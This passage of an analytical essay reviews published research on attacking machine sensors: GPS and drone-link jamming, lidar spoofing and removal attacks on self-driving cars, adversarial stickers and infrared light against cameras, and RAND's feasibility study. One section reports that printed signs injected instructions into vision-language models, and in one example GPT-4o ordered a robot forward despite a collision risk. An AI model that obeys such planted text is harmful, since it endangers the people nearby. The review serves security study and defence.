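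The cost-exchange ratio can't be calculated without prices for the flares, seekers and lasers, but better seekers probably moved it in the missile's favour. Signal processing costs a lot to design but much less to copy into each new missile, while every protected aircraft needs its own laser system. The missile side improved the sensor but still depended on infrared. Flares remain useful against older missiles.

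### Satellite navigation

A satellite navigation jammer that costs under $100 reaches only a few metres, but states jam signals on a larger scale. Russia systematically jams GPS along its border with Norway, according to *Electronic and Information Warfare*.

Better receivers help only if there are enough of them. The US military originally reserved the full accuracy of GPS for users with a cryptographic key, and everyone else got positions accurate to about a hundred yards. In the 1991 Gulf War, there weren't enough military receivers, so the forces had to use civilian ones and the government switched the restriction off. The key gave no protection against jamming, but anti-jamming equipment is also hard to supply in sufficient numbers, because someone has to buy it for every vehicle.

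Receivers can detect much of the spoofing they encounter. One method compares the receiver's readings with those of a second receiver at a known position. Another combines successive readings from a moving receiver, so that its antenna works like a larger one. Ross Anderson, who wrote the chapter, recommends both and discloses that he has invested in the company that developed the second.

The usual remedy for jamming is to add antennas. Brooks (2025), in *This anti-drone tech is used in Ukraine, NATO airspace after flyovers*, reports that Russian attack drones carry them. The attacker has to pay for new antennas with every drone, because the explosion destroys them.

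The Defense Science Board's *21st Century Military Operations in a Complex Electromagnetic Environment* (2015) found serious weaknesses in all seven areas of US operations it examined, including satellite navigation. The board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended spending $2.3 billion a year on electronic warfare generally for at least five years. Although it was arguing for a bigger budget, it concluded that responding to every problem defensively was "bound to be unaffordable". It proposed putting more effort into jamming the enemy, partly because an opponent could change a jammer's software within hours, while the US normally took years to adapt a large system.

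A vehicle can also navigate without any outside signal for some or all of the journey. It estimates its position from its own instruments, although small errors build up until something corrects them. Germany's V-1 flying bomb of 1944 steered by a magnetic compass and a gyroscope, so it had no radio guidance signal to jam. According to Price, American engineers proposed disrupting the compass by connecting railway lines into a loop about 60 miles long around London and running enough current through it to deflect the bombs. The loop would have needed 20 to 30 megawatts, the output of a large power station, whereas a Carpet jammer transmitted 5 watts. Allied troops overran most of the launch area before anyone could build the loop.

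### Drones in Ukraine

First-person-view (FPV) drones are small drones that a pilot steers by live video, usually over a radio link. Brooks describes hand-held and wearable jammers, made by the Danish company MyDefence, that cut the connection between drone and pilot. A pilot can change frequency, but the jammer's operator can follow. Jamming has become so widespread that Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. The cable replaces the radio link, but the drone can fly no further than the cable reaches.

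The other answer was to have the drone do part of the pilot's job. The Fourth Law, a company in Kyiv, makes a module called TFL-1 that uses machine vision to guide a drone on the last part of its flight. The pilot finds and marks a target, and the module then follows it in the camera image. RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, says the module covers the last 400 to 500 metres. DroneXL (2026) reports a range of up to 1,000 metres, even for a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour, and says the drone can complete its attack after losing all contact with the pilot.

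Armies adopted machine vision for drones because it was harder to jam than a radio link, which is evidence against the thesis that machine senses are the cheap part of a system to attack. A radio jammer can disconnect the pilot, but it doesn't affect the light reaching the camera. The drone still depends on the link for most of the flight because the pilot has to find the target, but DroneXL notes that Russian jamming is most severe in the final stretch.

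The module also costs little. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* puts its price at $100. A complete drone with the module costs $448 according to UNITED24 Media, or 18,500 hryvnias according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* gives a price of 48,000 hryvnias for a different model, which combines the module with thermal imaging, and says that guidance adds only 10% to the cost. At the exchange rate implied by the cheaper drone's two prices, 48,000 hryvnias is about $1,160, so the 10% also comes to roughly $100. The figures are consistent, but they largely come from the companies that sell the equipment. According to Hubina (2025), *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*, The Fourth Law also says that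 it designed the module for production of hundreds of thousands a month.

The evidence on hit rates is weaker. UAS Vision and RBC-Ukraine report that the first ten trial launches all hit their targets. Ten launches are too few to establish a rate near 100%, since a module that hit 74% of the time would still hit all ten targets about one time in twenty. The site razomua.media reports that guidance makes strikes two to four times as effective as those by ordinary drones, but does not give the underlying hit rates.

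The ratio is enough for a rough calculation. Suppose the $448 drone would cost $348 without the module and would then hit its target 20% of the time. The 20% is an assumption, used only for illustration.

| | No module | Module doubles the hit rate | Module quadruples the hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of drone | $348 | $448 | $448 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Cost per hit | $1,740 | $1,120 | $560 |

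The module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by about 29% from any starting rate, for instance from 20% to 26%. It would still be worth buying even if the sellers were exaggerating a good deal. It would save more on the thermal-imaging drone, because each miss wastes more money.

The cost to the jamming side is less clear. Existing jammers can still stop a drone before its pilot has marked a target, but the new module makes them less effective close to the target, where their users most need them. By its sellers' account, the module has kept this advantage for at least a year. The Fourth Law first presented it publicly in July 2025, and in July 2026 DroneXL still described the guidance as working after a complete loss of communication.

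The next move would be to deceive the camera or block its view. Published figures on decoys and visual disguise against these modules are scarce, and the trials offer little evidence about targets that somebody has tried to hide. Because a person still chooses the target, a decoy has to fool the pilot first. Disguise could keep the pilot from finding the target or make the module lose it later.

Older contests suggest hiding from a camera can be worthwhile. In October 1943, smokescreens at Gdynia spoiled the first bombing run of two American bomber groups, which then had to fly through the anti-aircraft fire again. But decoys take more work to build as sensors improve. Germany set up radar reflectors in open country to imitate towns. After British bombers received a sharper ground-mapping radar in late 1943, a convincing imitation needed about 500 carefully aligned reflectors per square mile.

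## What has been shown against lidar, and what did it take?

In 2015, researchers fooled a lidar from about 1 metre away. By 2025, another group could do it from 110 metres, with the lidar on a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour. Most published tests measure only the point cloud or the detector's output. Two teams have attacked a vehicle while self-driving software controlled it, and neither vehicle went faster than 15 kilometres an hour.

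### From 1 metre to 110

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, report the 110-metre result and survey eight earlier attacks on real lidars. None worked from more than 15 metres. Five used a stationary lidar. In the other three, the target moved at 0.4 or 5 kilometres an hour, or travelled alongside the attacker.

The number of false points attackers could add grew faster than the range of their attacks. The 2015 attack sent the lidar's own pulses back to it, like the radar repeaters described earlier. It could add more than 200 points, but only at distances beyond the attacker. In 2017, a team placed about 10 points closer than the attacker by predicting when the lidar would fire, and by 2020 the number had reached about 200. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues produced more than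 6,000 from up to 10 metres away.

A real car close ahead returns about 2,000 points. An attacker with only 200 points had to exploit a weakness in the detector by finding a sparse pattern that the detector would classify as a car. With 6,000 points, the attacker can imitate the whole car without relying on such a weakness. In the 2024 tests, though, individual points were typically about 10 centimetres out of place, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans.

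Removal attacks improved as well. In 2017, researchers made a metal plate about 40 centimetres across disappear for less than four seconds. In the 2024 study, a detector missed five real cars in each of 100 scans over more than ten seconds.

### Nine lidars instead of one

Nearly all the early evidence came from one product, a 16-beam spinning lidar from 2016. Sato and colleagues checked whether the results applied to other lidars. They studied nine, three older and six newer, and measured the effects of attacks in detail on seven.

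The attacker could draw a precise false shape only on the 2016 model, one of the two older lidars among the seven. The other older lidar fires two beams at once, so false points appeared in pairs at equal distances. The attacker could add more than 9,000 of them but could not arrange them in a chosen shape. The newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or mark them with a pattern, so the attacker could not predict the pulses. Some false points still appeared at random distances, with 28 on one newer lidar and more than 19,000 on another.

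Earlier papers on false obstacles assumed that an attacker could inject a chosen pattern, and the 2024 study shows that this isn't true of lidars in general. A car with a newer lidar may still brake for a random cluster of points, but an attacker can't reliably make it detect a particular object in a particular place.

Removal attacks depended less on the lidar model. The most effective version floods the lidar with pulses, so that real surfaces appear at random distances or vanish, and the attacker doesn't need to predict anything. This is jamming, although papers on lidar usually call it spoofing. It removed 78% and 72% of the points in the attacked part of the view on the two older lidars, and 80% and 91% on two newer ones.

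Of the other three lidars, a newer one with an unusually tall field of view lost only 25% of its points overall, but it lost much more in the middle of the view, where cars appear. Another lost just 28 points, but the researchers had no suitable laser for it, so this doesn't show that it was better protected. The third, which marks its pulses, lost about 2% of its points.

The researchers then used the measured removal rates and Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving system, to simulate a car approaching a stationary one at 40 kilometres an hour. They ran each condition ten times. If the attack began when the cars were at least 18 metres apart, the simulated car crashed every time with each of the two older lidars and with the newer one that had the tall field of view. It never crashed with the lidar that marks its pulses. In one of the crashes, the detector briefly found the stationary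 car and then lost it. A removal attack can therefore succeed without hiding the object in every scan, if the remaining detections are too few for the car to act on.

The detector's training also made a large difference. Sato and colleagues compared five copies of one detector, each trained on different data. Two recognised a car from as few as ten points and were hard to blind but easy to fool with false points. Two others had the opposite weakness. Heat-seeking missiles have a similar trade-off.

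These experiments all used stationary lidars. They also left out the lidars that robotaxi companies such as Waymo build for their own use, because the researchers couldn't buy them.

### A car at 60 kilometres an hour

To attack a moving car, the equipment has to keep its light on a distant lidar that is approaching quickly. In a study presented in 2025, Sato and colleagues built a device that could do this and tested it on a private road. A person drove the car, which carried a lidar on its roof. A pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane and 10 metres from the device. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the device, and the researchers counted results from the last 70 metres before the pedestrian. They made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 kilometres an hour.

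They used a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 kilometres an hour, which excludes reaction time. A car at that speed takes three seconds to go from 70 metres away from the pedestrian to 20, so the attack had to hide the pedestrian for only about that long to leave the car too little room to stop.

The study reports how often the attack hid the pedestrian and how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack. Subtracting the second figure from 100% gives the share of scans in which the detector would have missed the pedestrian anyway. The table compares that share with how often the attack hid the pedestrian, for a newer lidar without pulse fingerprinting and for one with it. The attack figures are from the runs at 60 kilometres an hour.

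| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: missed without attack | No fingerprinting: missed under attack | Fingerprinting: missed without attack | Fingerprinting: missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
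| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

With the first lidar, the detector always found the pedestrian between 20 and 40 metres when there was no attack, and almost never did under attack. The attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of scans at every distance beyond 20 metres, whether the car was travelling at 10 kilometres an hour or 60.

The second lidar needed a stronger version of the attack, and the results are harder to interpret. Beyond 50 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian without an attack and never did under attack. But between 20 and 30 metres, it missed the pedestrian about half the time in either case, so the 50% "success rate" at that distance is not evidence that the attack had any effect. In the last 10 metres, the detector did better under attack than without it.

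The small sample probably explains that last result. A car at 60 kilometres an hour covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds. If the lidar makes ten scans a second, four runs give only about 24 scans for each 10 metres, and successive scans are not independent. Differences of ten or twenty percentage points could easily be chance, but the change from 0% to 100% beyond 50 metres could not.

For the second lidar, the road test shows that an attacker can delay detection, but not that the car would have hit anyone. If a pedestrian reappears at 40 metres, the car has 20 metres beyond its braking distance, or about 1.2 seconds, in which to react. Whether a real system would react in time depends on how it handles a pedestrian who appears in only some of the scans. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians at 25 metres also isn't a good guide to what a production car would do.

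The attack on this type of lidar had stronger results when nothing moved. In stationary tests on two fingerprinting lidars, it removed at least 96% of the points across a field 20 degrees wide. Outdoors, it hid a parked car 12 metres away in 98% of scans over 15 seconds. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker result on the road to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the distant lidar's light. They expect they could fix this but haven't yet shown it.

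They also injected a false wall in front of the car while it was travelling at 60 kilometres an hour. This test used an older lidar with a predictable firing pattern. The wall contained about 1,000 points on average when it was 20 to 30 metres from the car. This may have been enough to cause hard braking, since an injection attack needs to last only a few scans to do so, but a human was driving and the car did not react to the wall.

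### With software in control

The same team then attacked a small development vehicle while it was driving itself. The vehicle had an older lidar and was controlled by Autoware, a widely used open-source self-driving system. The test was *closed-loop*, meaning that the vehicle's reaction changed what its sensor measured next. The attack changed the vehicle's behaviour, which is the third level of success described earlier.

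In the removal test, the vehicle approached an inflatable model of a large car. It stopped 7 metres short when there was no attack, but drove into the model when its lidar was attacked. In the injection test, it stopped in front of a nonexistent wall and stayed there until the attack ended. The top speed was 5 kilometres an hour in the removal test, to avoid damage, and 15 in the injection test, the most the site allowed. Both tests took place at night on a closed road.

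These runs show that false lidar data can pass through a complete driving system and cause a crash. The paper gives no success rate for them, so they are weaker evidence of how often this would happen. The vehicle also found obstacles with a simple program that groups neighbouring lidar points, rather than a trained detector.

Nobody has yet combined the two halves of the experiment by attacking a car while it drove itself at 60 kilometres an hour. Sato and colleagues consider a crash at that speed very likely, since the detector fails at least as badly at high speed as at low speed. That inference is reasonable for a car with similar lidar and software, but weaker for commercial robotaxis, which the paper acknowledges may have their own countermeasures. According to the conference slides, the team warned five lidar suppliers and eight self-driving companies before publishing. One car manufacturer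 asked for more time to investigate.

### Lost position, mirrors and radio interference

A self-driving vehicle also uses lidar for *localization*, working out its position by matching each scan against a map or earlier scans. An error of 0.29 metres can be enough to take a car out of its lane on a local road. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked a ground vehicle outdoors from up to 50 metres away, and their removal attack caused position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres across three localization programs. All three programs relied on lidar alone, and the attack worked best in open places with few objects to match.

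In a follow-up paper, *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) found a way to attack in built-up surroundings too. In simulation, the share of attacks that caused an error of at least 3 metres rose from 22.8% to 87.2%, and in an indoor test it was close to 100%. But the indoor test used the same 2016 lidar as most of the early research, and the researchers expect the attack to have less effect on newer models.

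Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, attacked lidar with ordinary mirrors and no electronics. In electronic-warfare terms, a mirror is a decoy, like chaff. The lidar receives genuine echoes of its own pulses, but the mirror has redirected them, so the lidar places them where no object exists. A car running Autoware at 8 kilometres an hour stopped for a phantom vehicle that its detector had reported with up to 74% confidence. In a separate test with a stationary car, a mirror hid a traffic cone 4 metres away.

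The mirror experiment is an important exception to the pattern in the 2024 study because it used a newer lidar with 128 beams. Making the pulses unpredictable stops an attacker from imitating them, but a mirror reflects whatever the lidar sends. However, the attacker has to leave the mirror at the scene, where people and cameras may notice it.

Radio waves can also disturb a lidar by inducing currents in its circuits. Jin, Jiang and colleagues tested this on five lidars in *PhantomLiDAR* (2024). They hid an object from 5 metres away and, in a separate test, created more than 16,000 false points on the 2016 model. They could erase the entire point cloud on two of the lidars but only part of it on the other three.

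Researchers still worry most about attacks that flood a lidar sensor with light to remove objects from its view. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (April 2026) lists this among the most effective attacks on lidar. It cites earlier tests as evidence that existing countermeasures are not enough to keep a car from missing pedestrians.

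### What the equipment cost

Few of these studies report a cost. The table lists the reported costs and the most demanding conditions in which each attack worked.

| Study | Year | Equipment | Stated cost | Distance | Target speed | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacks in the survey by Sato and colleagues | 2015–2023 | Mostly lasers and laboratory instruments | None given in the survey | 1–15 m | Mostly stationary, at most 5 km/h | Detector |
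| Sato and colleagues, nine lidars | 2024 | Laser and laboratory instruments | None stated | Up to 10 m | Stationary | Detector; behaviour in simulation only |
| Sato and colleagues, road tests | 2025 | Laser with automatic tracking | $2,300 for the device, $11,400 for instruments and a laptop | Up to 110 m | 60 km/h | Detector |
| The same, closed-loop tests | 2025 | Same type of device | As above | From 40 m | 5 and 15 km/h | Behaviour |
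| Nagata and colleagues, outdoors | 2025 | Laser with automatic tracking | None stated | Up to 50 m | Moving, speed not stated | Position estimate |
| Nagata and colleagues, indoors | 2026 | Laser with automatic tracking | None stated | Not stated | Not stated | Position estimate |
| Yahia and colleagues | 2025 | Ordinary mirrors | About $60 | Mirrors beside the route | 8 km/h | Behaviour |
| Jin and colleagues | 2025 | Radio laboratory equipment | About $52,000 | 5 m | Mostly stationary | Detector |

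The price of the equipment is a poor guide to what an attack can achieve. The most expensive equipment worked from 5 metres, while the cheapest made a self-driving car stop. The survey gives no costs for the early attacks, so we can't tell whether attacks are getting cheaper. Longer range and higher speed did require more elaborate equipment.

The total for the road study is about $13,700, which is more than a vandal would normally spend but little for a criminal group or a state. In their slides, Sato and colleagues list "large deployment effort and cost" as a limitation and add that building the device takes a lot of engineering. The total covers only equipment, and the researchers' time may well have cost more.

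Later attackers would avoid some of that cost. About half of the road study's total went on one laboratory instrument, which the team chose because it made experimenting easier. The team says a much cheaper one could replace it with some extra engineering. Jin and colleagues expect that an attacker needs high-end equipment mainly to find a lidar's weak points and could then use something cheaper. Neither group built and tested the cheaper version, so its price and performance are unknown.

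The marginal cost is also unknown. The devices are reusable, so a second attack on the same type of lidar would need little new equipment. But someone still has to bring the device to a suitable road and set it up without attracting attention. The road study assumed a flat, straight road and a lidar at a known height, so an attacker would have to find those conditions or pay for a more capable device. A different lidar may also require a different laser or a new version of the attack, so an attacker targeting many kinds of car would have to pay for that work repeatedly.

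## What has been shown against cameras, and how much of it works outside the laboratory?

An attack on a camera can require only a sheet of paper, because the camera records whatever is in front of it, whereas a lidar attack usually has to send light into the sensor while it is waiting for an echo. Researchers have fooled camera systems with printed patterns, visible and infrared light, and most recently written words. Many of these attacks work most of the time against research models, but attacks had little success in the main test on production cars.

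### Printed patterns

Most of the research concerns traffic signs. Between 2018 and 2022, three groups designed stickers to hide signs from detectors. According to Wang and colleagues, who later tested all three designs on production cars, the groups reported success rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% against the models they had used to design the stickers. An attacker seldom has the manufacturer's model, so it matters more whether an attack *transfers*, meaning it also works on a model that wasn't used to design it. The three papers' transfer rates averaged 51.6%.

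*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), an early test of a commercial product, reported that printed signs consistently fooled one car's sign recognition in real driving.

Patterns can also corrupt distance estimates. Some vehicles have *stereo cameras*, two cameras side by side that view each object from slightly different positions. Software matches each point in one image to the same point in the other and calculates distance from the shift between them, which is larger for nearer objects. A wrong match therefore gives a wrong distance. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) tested, in simulation and with real stereo cameras, a printed camouflage texture that makes an object blend into the background. With the texture in view, a full set of driving software missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

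### Visible light, infrared and lasers

Projected light can cause the same kind of error. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how a team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The stereo camera system behind it measured part of the vehicle as closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. The team found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The announcement gives no success rate. It reports that an ordinary striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker.

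Unlike a projected checkerboard, near-infrared light is invisible to people. Many camera sensors respond to it unless a filter blocks it, and some carmakers leave the filter out because it makes the camera worse in the dark. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) used near-infrared light to alter how traffic signs appear to cameras, with equipment that cost less than $50. They put the price of earlier infrared laser attacks in the thousands of dollars, and of infrared projectors in the tens of thousands.

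Zimmer and colleagues drove a camera towards the signs from 30 metres away and gave the images to sign-recognition models. They tried five tasks, such as making a 100 km/h limit read as 30 km/h. Depending on the task, the attack succeeded in 80% to 99% of images when the camera moved at 10 km/h and in 84% to 98% when it moved at 30 km/h. These figures count single images, and a car that read the sign correctly in the rest might still act on the correct reading. The outdoor site was fairly dim, at about 1,000 lux. Wang and colleagues tested production cars in sunshine 25 to 30 times as bright, which would wash out much of the infrared pattern.

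In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) placed an infrared display on the sign and report high success rates against 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. The attack needs a camera without an infrared filter, and it suits dusk, dawn and night, when the camera uses longer exposures. The attacker has to visit the sign beforehand to install the display.

Laser attacks are harder to carry out. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) reviews an attack in which a laser aimed at a car's camera made the software read a red traffic light as green, or green as red. The attacker had to track the car and synchronise the laser with its camera. Another team pointed a laser at the traffic light instead and reached success rates of up to 100% indoors with a slow vehicle. Even just dazzling the camera requires tracking because, as Zimmer and colleagues note, the light has to stay on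 the lens of a moving car.

### Words that a robot obeys

Some newer robots and experimental driving systems use a *vision-language model*, a model trained on images and text together, to interpret a scene and choose an action. Because such a model can read, an attacker can try to control it by placing written instructions in the camera's view. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path. They printed signs telling the robot to go ahead, photographed the signs with its camera in varied positions and lighting, and recorded how often the model's command was to proceed.

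| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

In one example, GPT-4o's written output identified the risk that the robot could collide with something if it moved forward, but the model took the sign as evidence that moving was safe. A sharper camera would not have helped, because the model already had the right information about the scene and gave the sign too much weight.

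Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to misdirect than the other model because it was better at reading text. If they are right, improvements in reading could make robots more vulnerable unless developers also teach them which signs to ignore. Both models are older than today's leading ones, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

The researchers also ran a closed-loop simulation in which a drone had to choose between two roofs. It always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but when the debris-covered roof had a sign on it, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. This is the third level of success described earlier, a change in behaviour, although only in simulation.

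A sign's success depended on both its wording and its appearance. In tests on a driving system, GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, but changed its decision when the researchers changed only the sign's colours. In the drone task, a sign with poorly chosen words succeeded 6% of the time, even with an optimised appearance. A sign with well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 26% of the time, and optimising both words and appearance raised the rate to 73%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English could also work, so some bystanders might not understand the instructions.

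In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) had a robot fetch a named object in a simulated home where they had placed labels printed with that object's name. The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%), and in some of them the robot picked up the wrong object and delivered it. The robot stored the false label in its map of the home, so the error lasted after the label was out of view. The memory that lets a car keep track of an object that briefly disappears can also preserve a brief deception.

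That result applies only to robots whose object recognition responds to written labels. The simulated robot's standard detector doesn't, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, to study the weakness. They chose the 59 trials from a set of 1,199 because the unmodified robot often failed without any attack. But the weakness is common among models that do respond to text. Iranmanesh and Liu cite a test of 99 vision-language models in which handwritten labels reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

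Text can also slow a robot down without giving it a false instruction. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies words in a scene that make a model reason for longer than it needs to.

### Why paper and lasers have different costs

A laser attack on a camera has a substantial marginal cost. Even if the attacker already owns the equipment, someone has to track each car and keep the beam on its lens. If two cars arrive together, the attacker may need two lasers.

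Almost all the cost of a printed pattern comes before the first attack, from designing it and checking that it works outdoors. After that, each copy costs little more than the printing, needs no operator, and can affect every passing vehicle that has the same weakness.

The sign has other drawbacks for the attacker. Someone has to put it up, probably in a public place, where anybody can photograph it or take it down. A laser leaves nothing behind. The infrared devices are in between, because people can't see their light but can find the equipment.

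A written instruction may take even less work to design, because the attacker chooses words instead of calculating a pattern for a particular detector. In Burbano and colleagues' tests, signs optimised on one set of images also worked on new ones, succeeding 71% to 91% of the time against GPT-4o and 51% to 67% against InternVL. The researchers only had to send each model images and read its answers, without access to its inner workings. They assumed the attacker knew the operator's standing instructions to the model, which a real attacker might have to guess.

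### Four production cars

Whatever an attack costs, it is of little use if it fails on a real product. The best evidence on whether attacks work on real products is the commercial study by Wang and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands in the United States and drove them past signs at 5 miles an hour. They made versions of the three older sticker designs based on two publicly available detectors, and tested each version three times on every sign function the cars had.

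Two of the 30 combinations had an effect, and both worked in all three runs. Both hid stop signs from the same car, whose speed-limit function was unaffected. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

The transfer rates those papers reported between research models were also a poor guide to which attacks would succeed on a particular car. The design with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations, and one of the two successes came from a design with a reported rate of 18.9%.

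Three runs are too few to rule out an attack on any one car, because an attack that worked half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. But the 28 unsuccessful combinations add up to 84 failed runs, so these stickers weren't a general threat to the four cars.

Wang and colleagues think a major reason is the cars' memory for signs, described earlier. To test this, they showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. When they recalculated older results to account for such a memory, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew everything about the detector.

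But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every sticker, and the car that two of the stickers fooled had it. Most of the failures may have happened because the stickers didn't transfer to the manufacturers' detectors. If so, an attacker who designed a sticker around one of those detectors might do better, although memory would still make hiding a sign harder than laboratory tests suggest.

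The study tested only attacks that hide signs, not attacks that show false ones, which such a memory would help. It also didn't test infrared light, and none of the cars recognized signs with a vision-language model, which might follow written instructions.

### Hiding a Jeep from a drone

Military analysts had reached a similar conclusion earlier, for different reasons. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the American research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined whether an enemy could hide a valuable object from AI that analyses aerial images, radar images and intercepted speech. They concluded that many such attacks were infeasible because the attacker would need to know too much and reach the sensor in impractical ways. They also found that ordinary concealment and interference were often cheaper and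 more effective.

One of their experiments measured how much it helps an attacker to know more about the target model. They trained a simple image classifier that was right 73% of the time, then attacked it digitally with different amounts of information about it.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
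| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the model did only 10 percentage points worse. That is weak support for the idea that secrecy stops such attacks, and the RAND team accepted that even an attacker without this knowledge could do serious damage. Secrecy mainly made more work for the attacker, who had to collect training data and build a substitute model. The team also warned that a small classifier might not represent a military system.

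The field test is better evidence for RAND's conclusion. The team put printed patches on a Jeep and filmed it with a drone from up to 400 feet. In digital tests, the patches had reduced detection to nearly zero in all three models. In the drone footage, they stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. For surveillance from much farther away, Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch might have to be the size of a football field, which is too big for a moving vehicle to carry.

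Video makes hiding harder still. Suppose that a patch works in 99% of images and the camera takes 30 a second. The detector will then find the vehicle on average once every

$$\frac{1}{0.01 \times 30} \approx 3.3\ \text{seconds}$$

which the RAND team considered enough to track it. The same calculation is less reassuring for a self-driving car, because a car at 60 kilometres an hour covers 55 metres in 3.3 seconds. If the images were independent, the chance of hiding an object in all 90 images over three seconds would be $0.99^{90}$, or about 40%.

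Printed patterns are also better suited to roads than to aerial surveillance. A car passes within a few metres of a sign, on a predictable path and at a predictable angle, so the attacker doesn't need an enormous patch. The failure above 100 feet is therefore weak evidence about whether attacks on cars would work.

RAND's clearest measurement of how well ordinary methods of attack work came from audio. Software that identified speakers was right 82% of the time on clean recordings, 70% with a specially calculated adversarial signal, and 56% with plain static. The comparison is relevant to cameras because someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign also has ordinary methods, such as covering or removing the sign. A calculated sticker is worth the extra trouble only if the attacker needs people to still see a normal sign.

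The RAND team studied only attacks that hide things and left decoys for later work, so its conclusion does not cover phantom obstacles, false signs or written instructions.

### Do newer attacks overcome these objections?

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, criticise the whole field for skipping the early stages of an attack. A real attacker first has to find out what system the target uses, get access to it and test ideas without being noticed. Many papers assume this access. The main example is an attack on hospital software that flags suspicious access to patient records, which assumes that a doctor or nurse has a complete copy of the detection model.

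This objection is weaker for cars than for hospital software. Anyone can buy or rent a car, as Wang and colleagues did, and Zimmer and colleagues point out that an owner can see on the dashboard how the car has read a sign. The manufacturer may never learn of the tests. The attacker still has to pay for the car, spend time on the tests, and repeat the work for each model.

Attacks that transfer well would reduce that expense. Zimmer and colleagues designed infrared patterns against one sign classifier and tried them on others in digital tests. Patterns designed against the simplest model worked on the more complex ones about 63% of the time, and patterns transferred between two full detectors more than 93% of the time. Nine out of ten patterns still worked with a second type of camera. The University of Florida attack may transfer more widely because it exploits the matching of two images,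 which every stereo system must do in some form.

These results address part of RAND's case, because the newer attacks work on physical objects, some from a moving car, and don't require a copy of the target model. But the commercial study also began with attacks that transferred well between research models, and nearly all of them failed. Infrared patterns need the same kind of test on production cars, in daylight and with the cars' own software in control.

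Such tests are still uncommon. Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and listed limited real-world testing among the main gaps. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives the same difference between detector errors and vehicle behaviour as a central reason for testing attacks on hardware, with the vehicle responding to its own sensor input.

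### Does the knowledge barrier still hold?

RAND published its report in December 2022, before AI systems could do much skilled engineering. Two later papers offer evidence on whether AI now lowers the barrier. Burbano and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, to suggest the wording for their signs, and the wording was the most important part of the attack. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, tested whether language models could work out how a sensor error would spread through a vehicle's software. They had otherwise given this task to human experts, and they saw potential for automating it.

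In both papers, AI did part of an expert's work, but experts designed the procedure and checked the results. Neither paper tested whether a person without that expertise could use AI to successfully attack a real vehicle, or measured how much money using AI would save.

Vision-language models may make attacks easier to prepare. If a company builds a robot around a publicly available model, an attacker can practise on that model instead of building a substitute. Burbano and colleagues tested unmodified models for this reason, and left open how much a company's own training would change the results.

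Lack of knowledge was only one of the barriers RAND found. In the Jeep test, the team assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of all three detectors, and the patches still failed once the drone was high enough. An AI system that supplied the same knowledge would not have changed that result.

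## Are machine senses cheaper to attack than human ones?

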